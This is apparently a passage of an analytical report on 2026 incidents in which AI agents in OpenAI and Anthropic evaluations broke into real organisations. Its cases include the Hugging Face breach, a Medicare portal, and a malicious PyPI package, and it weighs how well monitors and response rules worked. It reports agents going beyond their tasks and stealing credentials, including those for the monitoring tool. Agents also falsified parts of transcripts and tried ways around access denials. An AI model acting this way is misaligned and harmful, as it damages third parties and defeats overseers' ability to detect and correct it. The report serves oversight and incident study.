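OpenAI handled the 5 July alert better. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't yet know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. They treated the problem as a flaw in one service and resumed testing with agents that were still inclined to look for others. Agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

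OpenAI failed to detect the attack while it was happening. It lists no alert of its own between 5 and 19 July, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in without OpenAI's help. The alert on 19 July came from a separate run, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and responders found the Hugging Face credentials while investigating that run. By then, Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in their own evidence, so they might have connected the attack to OpenAI anyway.

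The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 entries in the service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. (In AISI's test nine days later, staff stopped every run within an hour.)

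### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI says these safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It gives separate evidence, of varying strength, for its classifiers, system prompt and Auto-review feature.

The classifiers that block dangerous cyber work would very likely have flagged what the agents wrote during ExploitGym. But the test asks for attacks, so the classifiers would flag an agent whether it attacked its assigned target or Hugging Face, and OpenAI couldn't have run the test with them on.

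The second piece of evidence concerns prevention more than monitoring. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's Codex reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI writes that the tendency "can" drop this far, so the figure may be a best case. If the number of attacking agents had fallen from 700 by the same factor, about seven would have remained. A few agents can still do serious damage, but the 700 had built on each other's discoveries, and seven might never have reached Hugging Face.

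OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company doesn't say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions Auto-review flagged. Replaying a record can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, so it would probably have tried something else. A long series of refusals would at least have given staff another warning.

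OpenAI now runs a monitor on training and testing that reads a model's written reasoning as well as its tool calls. It says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

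An extra day's warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and OpenAI had already had two weeks' warning. Its new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the new monitor. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

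OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flag. If both limits had applied to the 19 July alert, and staff had met them, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents had read the stored passwords and keys. Both limits are targets, and a real response could take longer.

Even an hour's delay in investigating an alert can be too long. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a case, published by Microsoft on 5 November, in which an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting data from a store of secrets. According to the essay, this is one case and not a typical speed. A team that began investigating an alert six minutes after such an agent started would be too late, so only a check that runs before the call could prevent the theft.

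OpenAI's investigation also suggests that a monitor should pay more attention to an agent that has worked for hours on a task no model has ever solved than to one making normal progress. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason.

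### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

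Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. The access took place on 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in Canberra). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

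The first delay was a failure to detect the access. Nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Services Australia noticed it as it happened. OpenAI then knew about the access for at least 29 days before it told the agency, so the second delay was a failure to act. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives both July and mid-August as the time of discovery, and if July is right, OpenAI waited longer than that.

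Services Australia's staff could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, almost three months after the agent had used it. Anyone else who found it during that time could have used it too. A company that has just searched billions of runs may reasonably want to check a finding before reporting it, but an early warning, even an uncertain one, would have let the agency begin repairs in August.

OpenAI had sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. TechRadar reports that OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company also disclosed that its models had retrieved data from a Victorian health reporting system and inferred hidden details of a New South Wales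 parks database. At an Australian inquiry, it admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude models had reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had broken into real organisations.

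The models were taking tests in which they had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a piece of hidden text. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, the partner's environment was connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data.

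Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In all four, its reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but none of the runs stopped for that reason. A monitor that read the reasoning could have found evidence of the problem, but one that read only the tool calls might have missed it, because breaking into systems was the assigned task.

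The victims didn't raise an alarm either. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The removal limited the package's spread, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only from its own review in July.

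Spot checks would have been a poor way to find these incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A reviewer picking runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic found them quickly because it knew what kind of behaviour to search for.

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to discover what its agents had done but much quicker to tell the people affected than OpenAI was in the Medicare case:

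| Case | First access to internal systems or data | Discovery by the AI company | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, 9 days later | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the break-in itself |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days after discovery |
| Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest | 24 July, 85 to 114 days later | 27 July, 3 days after discovery |

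Like OpenAI, Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but it gives no test results to support this. Its classifiers might well have blocked the hacking, but they would presumably have blocked the intended exercise too.

### Three calls that auto mode blocked

Anthropic's own staff use auto mode by default in Claude Code, and Anthropic has described three actions that it blocked inside the company:

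- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods, which are units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
- Somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

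Here the call itself was the signal, and the classifier blocked it before it ran, without needing anyone on duty. Claude then found a safer way to continue or asked the user. If a monitor had reviewed the second action half an hour after it ran, the training jobs might already have been gone.

Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product. It doesn't say how many actions auto mode blocked over the same period, how many of those were harmless, or whether similar actions got through. We also can't tell whether other protections, such as limits on the account's permissions, would have stopped the same actions.

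Counting blocked calls wouldn't show how many accidents auto mode prevented either. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked call, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March. Gusto's figure could therefore reflect many prevented accidents or hardly any.

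### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI had a large programme for monitoring the coding agents its own staff use well before the Hugging Face attack. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its calls, and sends suspicious cases to people for review.

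In its first five months, the programme covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read carefully. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

Reviewers followed up on one alert too late to affect the session that triggered it, but their review improved later sessions. An agent had received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction before it switched to a permitted approach. Reviewers found that the wording of the developer's prompt had encouraged these attempts. OpenAI changed the prompt, and similar cases became less frequent but didn't disappear.

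The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, and others that nobody had reported. This is a useful check, but employees tend to report what is easy to notice, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to catch too. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic.

Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the programme, mostly in custom or local setups. If there were 20 million sessions in total, up to 20,000 could have gone unmonitored, or up to 20 for every moderate alert. These sessions may also be riskier than average, since custom setups can lack the standard restrictions.

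That percentage counts only internal coding agents, so it leaves out a much larger gap. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on coding and not on research workloads, which include training and testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests. OpenAI could therefore accurately report almost complete coverage in March and still have no such monitor on about 700 attacking agents in July.

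### What the published cases leave out

All these cases became public because somebody detected them. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in, and OpenAI and Anthropic found the others by searching old records. These accounts can't include incidents that the victim didn't notice and the company never searched for. Calls that a monitor blocked mostly go unreported as well. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the published cases, because the numbers of dangerous calls and successful blocks are unknown.

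Manifold Security keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The company sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list contained 59 incidents on 30 October. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. The root cause was fully public in only 24% of cases, and the exact model and version in 12%. Without knowing which model was involved, what permissions it had and what monitors were in use, other companies can't tell whether their own agents could do the same.

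The true number of incidents could be far higher than 59. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* puts the number of agent breaches that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking into in the tens of thousands. The article gives no source for the figure and doesn't define a breach. The figure could include failed attempts and trivial violations, so it can't be compared with Manifold's list.

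Companies also influence what outside investigators can examine. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and access to more than a thousand full transcripts, which is unusually generous. But OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

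The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish which safeguards were active, what caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR estimates that such an investigation could take weeks or months. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover how OpenAI responded or what it planned to change. OpenAI has therefore given the only public explanation of why the run continued after 27 June, in one sentence about the on-call staff's advice.
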